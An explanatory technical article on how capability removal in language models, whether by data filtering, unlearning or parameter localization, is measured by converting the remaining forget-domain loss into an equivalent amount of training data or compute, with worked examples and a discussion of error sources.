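# Reporting what remains after unlearning, filtering or localization as an equivalent amount of training data

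## Three ways to remove a capability, and the problem of measuring what is left

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous corpus. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical weights that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. A corpus taken from the internet covers subjects such as virology and network security, so the resulting model can help people who intend harm as well as researchers designing vaccines.

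Most safeguards leave that knowledge in the model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and use classifiers to screen what users send and what the model returns, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that a determined attacker may get past both. Attacks are even easier if a developer publishes the model's parameters, because anyone can then fine-tune the model, or continue training it on a small set of chosen text. This is why researchers are interested in models that lack the knowledge in the first place.

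The forget domain is the subject matter that researchers want to remove from a model, and the retain domain is everything they want to keep. In experiments, the forget domain is often a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine while keeping the closely related subject of biology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology from a model of English Wikipedia and Spanish from a model of bilingual children's stories. Researchers use stand-ins mostly because of cost. These experiments train many models from scratch, and models small enough to train many times are too weak to show a dangerous capability.

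Small models also do badly on exams, even without any intervention, so evaluators usually measure loss instead. Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each correct token, averaged over held-out text, which the model never saw in training. It is measured in nats, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of about 5% for the correct token, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. The forget loss is the loss on forget-domain text, and the retain loss is the loss on all other text. A good removal method raises the forget loss far above that of a baseline model, which is the same kind of model trained normally on all the data, while keeping the retain loss close to the baseline's.

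### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep the forget domain out of the corpus. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness, dropped the documents above a threshold, and pretrained a model from scratch on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the forget domain but also more harmless text. The classifier that did best in their tests relied on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model instead.

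Whole documents are a coarse unit for filtering. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English pages. They instead label individual tokens, and they tried two ways of using the labels. Loss masking keeps the forget tokens in the text as context but excludes the model's predictions of them from the loss, so those predictions don't update the model. Removal also excludes these predictions, but it replaces each forget token in the text with a blank placeholder. Masking keeps the surrounding sentence coherent, but the model may still learn useful representations of the forget tokens from processing them as context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

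Either kind of filtering must happen before training, and each training run produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. A developer who wants one version with virology for a vetted laboratory and another without it for the public has to pay for two runs.

### Unlearning after training

Post-hoc unlearning fine-tunes a finished model to do badly on the forget domain. The crudest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on that domain. Because this loss has no upper bound, gradient ascent can also ruin the rest of the model, so more careful methods train the model towards a definite target.

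Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and that later layers use to make the prediction. RMU fixes a random direction *u* and a scale *c*, then fine-tunes the model so that the activations *h(x)* on forget text *x* land near *c·u*. It does this by minimizing the squared distance ‖*h(x)* − *c·u*‖², in the notation of *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025). A second penalty keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced RMU, along with a widely used set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. An earlier version of that work steered activations in a direction computed by contrasting prompts about novices with prompts about experts, which was later replaced by the random direction,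 which has no particular meaning.

MaxEnt, short for maximum entropy, sets a target for the model's output. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, wanted the model to treat forget text as a freshly initialized network would, by guessing. For each token of forget text, their objective measures the gap (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the model's predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which each of the *K* tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/*K*. Fine-tuning shrinks that gap, while an ordinary prediction loss on retain text preserves the model's other abilities. This target is well defined, whereas nobody can say in advance how a model that had never read the forget set would answer questions about it, and such a model might well invent plausible falsehoods.

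A high forget loss after this sort of fine-tuning is weak evidence that the capability is gone, because the fine-tuning trains the model to predict badly on the forget data. If MaxEnt succeeded completely, the forget loss would be exactly ln *K*, the loss of uniform predictions, whatever information the parameters still contained.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

Localization lets the model train on the forget domain but controls where in the network the learning takes place, so that the developer can delete that part afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced the general technique, gradient routing, in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, backpropagation passes error signals backwards through the network to compute a gradient for each parameter, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the error. Gradient routing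 multiplies these signals by weights that depend on the data, where a weight of 1 leaves a signal unchanged and a weight of 0 blocks it. The forward computation, which produces the prediction, is unchanged. For language models, Cloud and colleagues added extra neurons to some layers, routed the updates from selected forget tokens towards them, and deleted them after training. Brief fine-tuning on retain data then repaired the damage from the deletion.

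Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM, is the variant that Shilov and colleagues developed. It adds nothing to the network and reserves a small part of it instead. A language model of the usual design, the transformer, is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a layer of neurons, which processes each position separately. In the Wikipedia experiment SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in every block. The treatment of a piece of text then depends on its label:

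| Training text | Parameters active in the prediction | Parameters that the update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled retain | All except the reserved ones, which are at zero | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved parameters to zero. The step in the middle row prepares the model for this by training it to predict retain text without them. SGTM also masks parameter gradients, computing them all normally and discarding the unwanted ones just before the update. The earlier method, from Cloud and colleagues, blocked the signal at the activations, which disturbs the gradients of every parameter earlier in the network.

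Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) extend the idea to several forget domains at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, attached a small module of extra neurons to each neuron layer for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. When the model trains on virology, the shared core of the network and the virology module make the prediction together. Every update changes the module, but only half of the updates in this experiment also change the core. Updating the core more often improves the model's performance on virology but stores more virology knowledge in the core. During training on general text, a randomly chosen module is sometimes active, so that general performance does not depend on which modules are present. Leaving out a module after training removes the model's capability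 in that domain, so one training run with four modules gives sixteen possible configurations. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied GRAM to its production models.

### Label errors and absorption

All three approaches depend on someone identifying the forget domain, and labels at the scale of a pretraining corpus are bound to be imperfect. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology, built by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, that caught 98% of the relevant material. Only 44% of what it flagged was relevant, and using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. A stricter threshold would discard less harmless text but miss more hazardous text. With filtering, the model trains on each missed document exactly as it does on any other.

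Localization may tolerate missing labels better, because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues named absorption: unlabelled forget text tends to update the reserved parameters too. In their explanation, labelled forget text creates useful features in the reserved region, and those features then help to predict related unlabelled text. This makes the errors on that text smaller, which reduces the pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same features. In one demonstration, they confined the updates for a single token, "California", to one dimension of the network's internal representation. Tokens such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same dimension, although their updates had not been confined to it. The explanation requires the reserved region to help predict unlabelled text, and the effect did not appear in DEMix, an older design in which each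 domain's module works in isolation.

Shilov and colleagues looked for the mechanism more directly. They showed test examples to an SGTM model of the bilingual stories with all masking switched off, and measured how strongly each example would change the reserved parameters and the others, relative to the parameters' size. Spanish text, the forget domain, acted mainly on the reserved parameters, and English text mainly on the others. This supports absorption, but the other parameters responded only slightly more to English than to Spanish, which seems to suggest that more Spanish gets through than the model's final losses indicate. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues, who rely on the same effect when half of GRAM's training text has no labels, still say the absorption account needs direct investigation.

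Absorption is a matter of degree, so some of the missed forget text will train the parameters that remain after deletion, and a developer would like to know how much of it does.

### Two questions about what is left

The forget loss does not give that amount directly. Shilov and colleagues note that lowering a loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and computation than lowering it from 3 to 2. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 10.8, so a model with a loss of 10 has learned very little. It can reach 9 by learning little more than which tokens are common. To go from 3 to 2, a model has to get better at grammar, context and facts. An intervention that raises the forget loss from 2 to 3 therefore cancels far more learning than one that raises it from 9 to 10, even though a results table shows both as a rise of one nat.

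Accuracy is no easier to interpret. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose lowered their model's score on questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. The model lost a third of its margin over chance, but we can't tell from this how much training text about weapons that third represents. Some recent papers therefore express the result in more familiar terms, as the amount of forget-domain text or computation an ordinary model would need to perform equally well.

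Such a figure measures how much the model still knows. Someone who plans to publish a model's parameters also worries about how easily an attacker could teach it the rest. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses the term tamper resistance for the difficulty of recovering a suppressed capability by fine-tuning. The usual measure is the relearning cost, which is the number of tokens or steps of fine-tuning on forget-domain text that the treated model needs to match the baseline.

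A model's current performance and the amount of training it needs to recover can both be expressed as a number of forget-domain tokens, so they are easy to confuse, but they can support opposite conclusions about how much was removed. After MaxEnt, a model may predict virology text no better than an untrained network and yet recover quickly, because the fine-tuning suppressed the knowledge without removing it. Cloud and colleagues reserve the term "robust unlearning" for models that lack the internal machinery for a task, not those that merely perform it poorly. A filtered model may do tolerably well on medical text, which it never trained on, because of what it learned from general English and biology, but still need to train on a lot of medical text to match the baseline.

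## How a loss is converted into an amount of training

Researchers convert a model's loss into an amount of training by measuring how the loss of ordinary models falls with more training data, then finding the amount of data that gives an ordinary model the same loss. Suppose a developer trains several ordinary models that differ only in how much virology text they are trained on. The model trained on one million tokens of virology text has a forget loss of 4.0, and the one trained on ten million has a forget loss of 3.0. A treated model with a forget loss of 3.5 then predicts virology text about as well as an ordinary model trained on between one and ten million tokens of it.

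The reference curve, *L(D)*, is the measured relation between loss and the amount of training, *D*. For a treated model with loss *ℓ*, the equivalent amount of training is the *D* at which *L(D) = ℓ*, or *D = L⁻¹(ℓ)*. If *D* counts forget-domain tokens, this value is the treated model's exposure equivalent.

### Filling in the curve

Each point on the curve may require training a whole model, so researchers measure a few points and estimate the rest. Shilov and colleagues, who use exposure equivalents to measure how much unlabelled forget text leaks past SGTM, draw a straight line between the two nearest reference models. Rathi and Radford also draw straight lines, but on a plot of the logarithm of loss against the logarithm of compute. The choice of axes matters when the points are far apart. In the virology example, a straight line gives 5.5 million tokens on ordinary axes and 2.9 million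 on logarithmic axes. Loss usually falls quickly at first and then more slowly, so the true curve lies below a straight line on ordinary axes, and 5.5 million is probably too high.

The alternative is to fit a formula to all the points at once. Roland and colleagues use a power law in the number of training steps *s*, with three fitted constants *A*, *s₀* and *b*:

*L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−b)*

Solving for *s* gives the inverse:

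*s = (A/ℓ)^(1/b) − s₀*

By design, the formula has no constant term for the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach, so it gives an answer for every positive loss, even one below the baseline's final loss.

A fitted formula smooths out the noise in individual points but imposes a shape on the curve. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes test error as passing through phases as the training set grows, and it does not follow a power law until the second. A power law fitted to models trained on plenty of forget-domain text may therefore be wrong for models trained on almost none, and a successful removal method should produce a model like these.

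### What has to hold for the answer to mean anything

The reference curve has to fall throughout, because otherwise two amounts of training could give the same loss. More data normally lowers the loss, but runs with different random seeds end with slightly different losses, so a measured curve can rise where its points are close together. Averaging several runs at each point reduces the problem, and a formula like the one above avoids it because it always falls.

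The reference models should also differ only in how much forget-domain text they were trained on. A model trained on less text of every kind will be worse at virology partly because it is worse at English. Shilov and colleagues therefore hold the retain data fixed when they define the exposure equivalent, so that the treated model and all the reference models are trained on the same general text. Conversions into compute don't meet this condition, because a baseline model that is 1% of the way through its training has also been trained on only 1% of its general text.

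The losses being compared have to be measured with the same tokenizer and on the same held-out text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that one training corpus may seem to improve models faster than another on one validation set but more slowly on a different one.

If a model's output is corrected before its loss is measured, the reference curve needs the same correction. When Shilov and colleagues delete the reserved parameters, the remaining model may give some relevant tokens extremely low probabilities, which inflates the loss. For most of their results, they compensate by learning one adjustment for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, chosen to minimize the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss. These adjustments lower the forget loss, so comparing an adjusted model with an unadjusted reference curve would overstate what the model knows. For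 their exposure equivalents, they leave both the model and the reference curve unadjusted.

Finally, the conversion summarizes the capability with a single number, the loss. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* that the usual loss depends only on the probability of the correct token and ignores how that token ranks against the others. A correct token with a probability of 10% adds the same amount to the loss whether it is the model's first choice or its fifth, but a model that always chooses its most probable token would write the correct one only in the first case. A model with deleted parameters and an ordinary model with little exposure to virology could therefore have equal losses but write quite different answers about it.

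### Effective data transferred

Researchers were converting performance into data before anyone applied the idea to removed capabilities. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, wanted to know how much pretraining on English helps a model to learn the programming language Python. They trained some models on Python from scratch, and pretrained others on English before fine-tuning them on Python. They varied both the size of the model and the amount of Python, which they measured in characters, and defined three quantities:

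- *D_F*, the fine-tuning data, is the amount of Python on which the pretrained model is fine-tuned.
- *D_E*, the total effective data, is the amount of Python that a model of the same size would need, training from scratch on Python alone, to reach the same loss.
- *D_T*, the effective data transferred, is the difference *D_E − D_F*, which is the amount of Python that the pretraining was worth.

In one worked example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. Its pretraining was worth about 1,000 times as much Python, or 300 million characters.

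When fine-tuning data was scarce, a simple power law described the results, where *N* is the number of parameters outside the embeddings:

*D_T = k·(D_F)^α·N^β*

For models pretrained on English, the fitted constants were *k* = 19,000, *α* = 0.18 and *β* = 0.38. When half of the pretraining data was code in other programming languages, *k* rose to 210,000 and *α* fell to 0.096, while *β* stayed at 0.38. Hernandez and colleagues take a smaller *α* as a sign that the pretraining data is closer to the target. Because *β* is about twice *α* for English, making the model ten times larger increases the transferred data about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data.

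The law held over more than four orders of magnitude in model size and three in fine-tuning data, but it can be imprecise in individual cases. For the 40-million-parameter example, it gives about 140 million characters, roughly half the amount Hernandez and colleagues read directly from their curves.

An exposure equivalent uses the same inversion with different reference models. The reference models for Python were trained only on Python, so *D_T* includes everything useful that the pretrained model had learned from English. In an unlearning experiment, the reference models are trained on all the retain data. They benefit from general English and biology as much as the treated model does, so the exposure equivalent counts only the additional effect of forget-domain text. A perfectly filtered model should therefore have an exposure equivalent of about zero, although the estimate might be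 above zero if the reference models had been trained only on virology.

### The value of a prompt in data points

Researchers can also compare two methods over a range of performance. *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?* (Le Scao and Rush, 2021) compares two ways of fine-tuning the model RoBERTa-large to classify text. One adds a new output layer, or head, that learns to choose a class. The other uses a prompt that turns the task into filling in a missing word, such as "yes" or "no". The paper plots each method's accuracy against the number of training examples, from ten up to the full dataset.

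They then found the band of accuracies that both curves covered, calculated the area between the curves within it, and divided by the height of the band. If *n_H(a)* and *n_P(a)* are the numbers of examples that the head and the prompt need to reach accuracy *a*, and the band runs from *a₁* to *a₂*, the prompt's average advantage is:

*[1/(a₂ − a₁)] · ∫ [n_H(a) − n_P(a)] da, integrated from a₁ to a₂*

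The area between the two curves is measured in examples times accuracy, so dividing it by a range of accuracy gives a number of examples. This number is the average horizontal distance between the curves.

A prompt was worth 3,506 ± 536 examples on MNLI, a large set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and 752 ± 46 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Estimates for some smaller datasets were barely distinguishable from zero, such as 288 ± 242 on COPA. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the value was −424 ± 74, because the prompt did worse than the head. These ranges are standard deviations, which Le Scao and Rush computed by leaving out one of the four runs of each method in every possible combination. The experiments took 1,892 training runs, most under an hour long. The same number of runs would take far more compute if each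 were a pretraining run, as a curve of forget-domain exposure normally requires.

The average also depends on how one measures performance. Le Scao and Rush found that giving more weight to gains near the end of learning raised the prompt's value on MNLI and lowered it on BoolQ. Inverting the curve at a single loss avoids this problem. Replacing loss with a steadily increasing function of it, such as its exponential, moves the curve and the treated model's level together, so they still meet at the same amount of data. Interpolation between distant points can still shift the answer a little, and the answer holds only at that level of performance.

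### Tokens, compute and fine-tuning

Results for removal methods come in three units:

| Unit | What changes along the scale | Resulting figure |
|---|---|---|
| Forget-domain tokens | The amount of forget-domain text, with the retain data fixed | Exposure equivalent |
| Total training compute | The amount of text of every kind, and often the size of the model | Compute slowdown, penalty or ratio |
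| Fine-tuning tokens | How long the treated model itself trains to catch up with the baseline | Relearning cost |

The compute slowdown is the treated model's training compute divided by the compute a baseline needs to reach the same forget loss. The compute penalty expresses the same comparison as the percentage of baseline compute lost, so a 100-fold slowdown is a penalty of 99%. The compute ratio, which Roland and colleagues use, is the fraction of its training run that the baseline had completed when it reached the treated model's loss.

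The same reduction in compute can correspond to different reductions in text. Roland and colleagues compare models of one fixed size, so a baseline with a hundredth of the compute was trained on a hundredth of the text. Rathi and Radford increase parameters and tokens together, and compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a baseline with a hundredth of the compute has a tenth of the parameters and was trained on a tenth of the text. For their largest models, removing medical tokens caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, which corresponds to a baseline about 84 times smaller, trained on about 84 times less text, including 84 times less medical text.

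Fine-tuning tokens differ from pretraining tokens because the model has already learned a lot before fine-tuning starts. In the Python example, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters reached a loss that a new model would have needed about 300 million characters to reach. This ratio of about 1,000 to one depends on the size of the model and the amount of data it was pretrained on. If a treated model takes ten million fine-tuning tokens to relearn, that therefore doesn't mean it is ten million pretraining tokens behind the baseline.

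### Skill without exposure

An ordinary model trained on no identified forget-domain text still predicts such text much better than chance. Its loss on that text is called the zero-exposure loss, and it is the starting point of a reference curve that plots loss against the number of forget-domain tokens used in training. Most of the model's ability to predict the text probably comes from the retain data, though some may come from forget-domain text that the labels missed, like the scattered French phrases in GPT-2's training data.

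Hernandez and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations. Before any fine-tuning, their larger models predicted Python about as well as models trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the pretraining text. The pretraining text might have happened to contain that much Python, so they mixed in another 0.3%. If stray Python were the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective amount. The effective amount instead rose 4.5-fold, and they concluded that most of the original skill had transferred from English.

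Their power law can't describe this skill, because it gives zero transferred data when *D_F* is zero, so they entered a single character of fine-tuning data instead. For a model the size of GPT-3, this gave the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python. They call the estimate speculative because it extends the law far beyond the models and datasets they tested.

A compute figure can look alarming even when the model has had no exposure to the forget domain. In one experiment, Roland and colleagues trained small models on children's stories and filtered out four of the 48 topics. On stories about one of those topics, a deadline or time limit, the filtered model had a compute ratio of 0.65, meaning it did as well as the baseline had after 65% of its training. It had seen no stories labelled with that topic, but the other stories had taught it most of the necessary vocabulary and grammar.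 Measured in forget-domain tokens, the same model's exposure equivalent would be zero by definition, apart from random variation between runs.

The inversion becomes unreliable for models close to the zero-exposure loss. Suppose the reference curve has the same form as before, but in forget-domain tokens: *L(D) = A·(D + D₀)^(−b)*. Here *D₀* represents the amount of forget-domain text that the retain data is worth. If the treated model's loss is below the zero-exposure loss by a small fraction *ε*, the exposure equivalent is approximately:

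*D ≈ D₀·ε/b*

With *b* = 0.05, a loss 0.5% below the zero-exposure loss converts to about a tenth of *D₀*. But losses might easily vary by 0.5% between training runs. If the retain data is equivalent to 100 million tokens of virology, that much noise makes a model trained on five million tokens of virology indistinguishable from one trained on none. It would be better to report an upper limit, such as "less than about ten million tokens", than a precise small number.

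A treated model's loss may also be higher than the zero-exposure loss, in which case no amount of forget-domain text on the curve matches it. This is common after unlearning. For example, Rathi and Radford's RMU model began with about three times the loss of their model trained with token removal. Recording its exposure equivalent as zero would suggest that it retained as little forget-domain knowledge as a filtered model, but a high loss after unlearning doesn't establish that.

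### Small errors in loss and large errors in the answer

Conversions into compute magnify small differences in loss. Suppose that the loss of ordinary models follows *L = A·C^(−b)*, where *C* is training compute. A baseline trained with compute *C₀* ends with loss *L₀ = A·C₀^(−b)*, and a treated model that used the same compute has a higher loss *L*. The baseline would have reached *L* at some smaller amount of compute *C*, where *L = A·C^(−b)*. Dividing one equation by the other gives *L/L₀ = (C₀/C)^b*, so the slowdown is:

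*C₀/C = (L/L₀)^(1/b)*

If *b* is 0.05, the ratio of the losses is raised to the power of 20:

| Treated model's forget loss, compared with the baseline's | Compute slowdown | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher | 1.22-fold | 18% |
| 5% higher | 2.7-fold | 62% |
| 10% higher | 6.7-fold | 85% |
| 20% higher | 38-fold | 97.4% |
| 50% higher | 3,300-fold | 99.97% |

The formula also puts numbers on the contrast between equal drops in loss. On this curve, lowering the loss from 10 to 9 takes about eight times as much compute, and lowering it from 3 to 2 takes about 3,300 times as much. (A real curve would probably have a different slope at a loss of 10, but the contrast would remain.)

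The first row of the table also shows the effect of a measurement error. If the treated model's measured loss is 1% too high, the calculated slowdown is 22% too high, whether the true slowdown is 5-fold or 5,000-fold. For a loss of 2.5, a 1% error is 0.025 nats. If the treated and baseline losses each have an independent error of 1%, the typical error in the slowdown is about 32%. When the slowdown is large, an error in *b* can distort it even more, for instance if a researcher borrowed *b* from another experiment.

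The flatter the curve, the more it magnifies an error in the loss. Where *b* is effectively 0.5, a 1% error in the loss changes the estimate by only about 2%. The inversion is close to useless where the curve is almost flat. Hernandez and colleagues had this problem with their largest Python datasets, where extra data changed the loss so little that small variations in performance could change the estimate a lot. They call the estimation "poorly conditioned" in that range.

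Error bars should therefore be calculated for the loss first, and each end then converted separately. Suppose the estimated slowdown is 100-fold and the treated model's loss is uncertain by 2% either way. With *b* = 0.05, the slowdown could range from about 67-fold to 149-fold. This interval is nearly symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, so it makes more sense to report the uncertainty as a factor of 1.5 than to write "100 ± 40".

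The average slowdown across training runs depends on whether the losses are converted before or after averaging. If one run ends with a loss 10% above the baseline's and another with a loss 20% above it, the slowdowns are 6.7-fold and 38-fold, which average about 23-fold. Averaging the two losses first gives about 16-fold. The higher figure comes mostly from the worse run, so papers should state which order they used.

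Repeated runs of the treated model also capture only part of the uncertainty. Roland and colleagues train each method with three random seeds and report 90% intervals for the mean compute ratio. They state that these intervals leave out the uncertainty in the reference curve, which they fit to the pooled baseline runs. To limit errors from the fit, they use the same curve to convert the baseline's final loss into a step count, so a bias that changes the treated and baseline step counts by the same proportion cancels in the ratio. A bias that varies along the curve would still distort the ratio, and this is more likely when the two models' losses are far apart.

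The choice of formula adds another uncertainty. Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, models the loss directly instead of converting it into effective data:

*L(p, f) = (A·p^(−α) + G)·f^(−β) + E*

Here *p* is the amount of pretraining and *f* the amount of fine-tuning data. The transfer gap *G* limits how much pretraining can help, and *E* is a floor on the loss that more pretraining or fine-tuning data cannot lower. Barnett fitted the formula to five datasets, using a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The estimated floor ranged from 0.54 for an invented encyclopedia to 2.68 for the genome of a house cat.

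Such a floor can change a slowdown considerably. Suppose the baseline's loss is 2.5, and compare the power law above, which has no floor, with one that has a floor of 1.5 and the same slope at the baseline's loss. If a treated model's loss is 10% higher than the baseline's, the slowdown is 6.7-fold without the floor and 6.0-fold with it. If the loss is 50% higher, the slowdown is about 3,300-fold without the floor and about 660-fold with it. Running more seeds would not reveal this fivefold difference, because every seed's loss would be converted with the same formula.

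## Experiments that train reference models on known amounts of data

With enough reference models, a researcher doesn't have to assume a formula for the curve. Shilov and colleagues used this approach to measure how much SGTM learns from forget text that wasn't labeled as such.

### The bilingual stories experiment

The corpus was TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories in English, plus a Spanish translation of every story by the model Claude 3 Haiku. Spanish was the forget domain. The Spanish stories had more tokens than the English ones (718 million versus 466 million) because the tokenizer was built mainly for English and breaks Spanish into more pieces.

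Shilov and colleagues knew the true language of every story, so they could withhold any share of the labels. In one run, they withheld the labels from 20% of the Spanish, so the model trained on about 574 million labelled Spanish tokens with SGTM's masking and 144 million unlabelled ones that could update any parameter. After training, they deleted the reserved parameters and measured the loss on held-out Spanish stories.

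The reference models trained normally on all the English stories plus a known amount of Spanish, which varied from model to model. The SGTM model's forget loss fell between the losses of two of them, and a straight line between those two points gave an exposure equivalent of 965,000 tokens. Leakage is this figure divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish:

*965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.0067*

On average, then, 149 tokens of unlabelled Spanish improved what was left of the SGTM model as much as one token would have improved an ordinary model. For the largest model (64 million parameters), leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. At 40%, the model saw 287 million unlabelled tokens, which this range makes equivalent to between 1.4 and 5.7 million tokens of ordinary exposure.

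The exposure equivalent also gives the share of the Spanish that a filter would have to catch to match SGTM. In the 20% run, the equivalent was 965,000 tokens, or 0.13% of all the Spanish. A filter would therefore have to catch about 99.87% of the Spanish to reach the same forget loss, whereas SGTM needed labels for only 80% of it. The hazardous-biology classifier described earlier caught only 98%.

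### The formal definition

Shilov and colleagues give a formal definition in an appendix. In simplified notation, it is:

*Leakage = |F_ref| / |F_unlabelled|*

*F_unlabelled* is the forget text that the SGTM model saw without labels. *F_ref* is the forget text that an ordinary model must train on to reach the same forget loss. The bars denote the number of training samples, which are stories here, but the worked example counts tokens. Both counts give the same ratio if the stories in the two sets have the same average length.

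The definition also requires both models to train on the same retain data, but the formula for this condition seems to contain a slip. As printed, the reference model's retain data consists of the labelled forget text and the unlabelled retain text, but the first item should presumably be the labelled retain text. With the printed formula, every reference model in the 20% example would train on 574 million tokens of Spanish before the researchers added any, and its Spanish would already be far better than the SGTM model's. The formula would also leave out the labelled English stories, which are a quarter of the English. According to the main text, the reference models train on the complete retain dataset, which is the sensible reading.

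### Why every filter has a leakage of one

A filtered model is an ordinary model that trained on the forget text its filter missed. Its exposure equivalent is therefore the amount of that text, and its leakage, which is the exposure equivalent divided by the same amount, is always 1. So leakage is useful for comparing SGTM with filtering in general, but not for comparing one filter with another. A filter that misses 1% of the Spanish text has the same leakage as one that misses 40%, although the first leaves about 7 million tokens in the training data and the second 287 million.

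Leakage can also mislead in comparisons between two localized models. Suppose one has a leakage of 0.02 with 10 million unlabelled tokens, and another has a leakage of 0.005 with 200 million. The second has lower leakage, but its exposure equivalent is 1 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for the first. The developer of a dangerous system cares about the total, so a paper that reports leakage should also report the exposure equivalent. It should report the retain loss too, because a filter that discards half of the English along with the Spanish still has a leakage of 1 if the reference models train on the same reduced English.

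### What could bias the estimate

Some of the 965,000 tokens may reflect the effect of labelled Spanish rather than unlabelled text. A model's embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent each token in its vocabulary, and they make up about 40% of the parameters in the 64-million-parameter model. Many Spanish tokens never occur in the English stories, so in this experiment Shilov and colleagues let the labelled Spanish update the embeddings as well as the reserved parameters. The embeddings remain after the reserved parameters are deleted, and any information they retain from the labelled Spanish lowers the forget loss and raises the exposure equivalent. The denominator of the ratio includes only unlabelled tokens, so leakage overstates the unlabelled text's contribution. An SGTM run with perfect labels would show the size of this effect. Its leakage would be undefined because the denominator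 would be zero, but its exposure equivalent could still be calculated.

Other errors make the SGTM model look as if it had seen less Spanish than it did. The reference models saw the same English as the SGTM model, but they probably learned more from it. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model finished with about the same loss on English as a filtered model had after 80% of its training. A model that is worse at English stories is likely to be somewhat worse at Spanish ones too, if only because it is worse at following a plot. The deletion may also inflate the loss on Spanish, and the leakage experiment doesn't correct for this.

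One remedy would be to stop training the reference models early, when their loss on English matches that of the model being tested. Shilov and colleagues use checkpoints matched this way in a fine-tuning test, but not to measure leakage. They did check that the 1% run had a higher Spanish loss than the filtered model at every level of English loss, so a general loss of ability can't explain the whole result.

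Interpolating linearly between reference models tends to overestimate exposure, which is an error in the other direction. These biases partly offset each other, but nobody has measured them separately, so it seems safer to treat the result as "around a million tokens".

A small leakage in tokens can still have a large effect on the loss, because the first tokens of a new language teach a model the most. Suppose that an ordinary model's Spanish loss falls by the same amount each time its exposure doubles, starting from 10,000 tokens. By 965,000 tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7%, the model would already have made 48% of the improvement that it makes by 144 million. The real curve may be quite different, and with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM ended with nearly the same forget loss as a perfectly filtered model.

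The domain also affects how easily small exposures can be measured. Spanish is an easy case because English stories teach a model little about Spanish vocabulary. The reference curve should therefore be steep at small amounts of Spanish, making an exposure equivalent of a million tokens easy to distinguish from zero. The effect of a million tokens of virology might be too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

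Shilov and colleagues chose the unlabelled Spanish at random, so it didn't differ systematically from the labelled Spanish. A real classifier tends to miss text that is unlike its training examples, such as a dangerous method described in passing in a chemistry article. Absorption may be weaker for such text. Roland and colleagues list non-random label errors as an open question for their own method.

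### Leakage in larger models

Shilov and colleagues repeated the experiment with models of four sizes, and the larger models had lower leakage at every level of missing labels. They increased the training text roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but reserved one attention head and 64 neurons in every block at all four sizes. Their settings imply the following approximate quantities:

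| Model's parameters | Training text | Reserved share of each neuron layer | Reserved parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 140 million tokens | 12.5% | 0.11 million |
| 18 million | 330 million tokens | 6.3% | 0.25 million |
| 34 million | 630 million tokens | 4.2% | 0.54 million |
| 64 million | 1.2 billion tokens | 3.1% | 1.2 million |

The reserved share of neurons shrinks as the models grow, so setting aside a larger part of the network doesn't explain the fall in leakage. But the number of reserved parameters still rises about elevenfold, because the larger models have more blocks and more connections per neuron, while the training text grows only about eightfold. Model size, the amount of text and reserved capacity all change together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A developer who reserved 64 neurons per block in a model a thousand times larger would be extrapolating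 from only an eightfold range of sizes.

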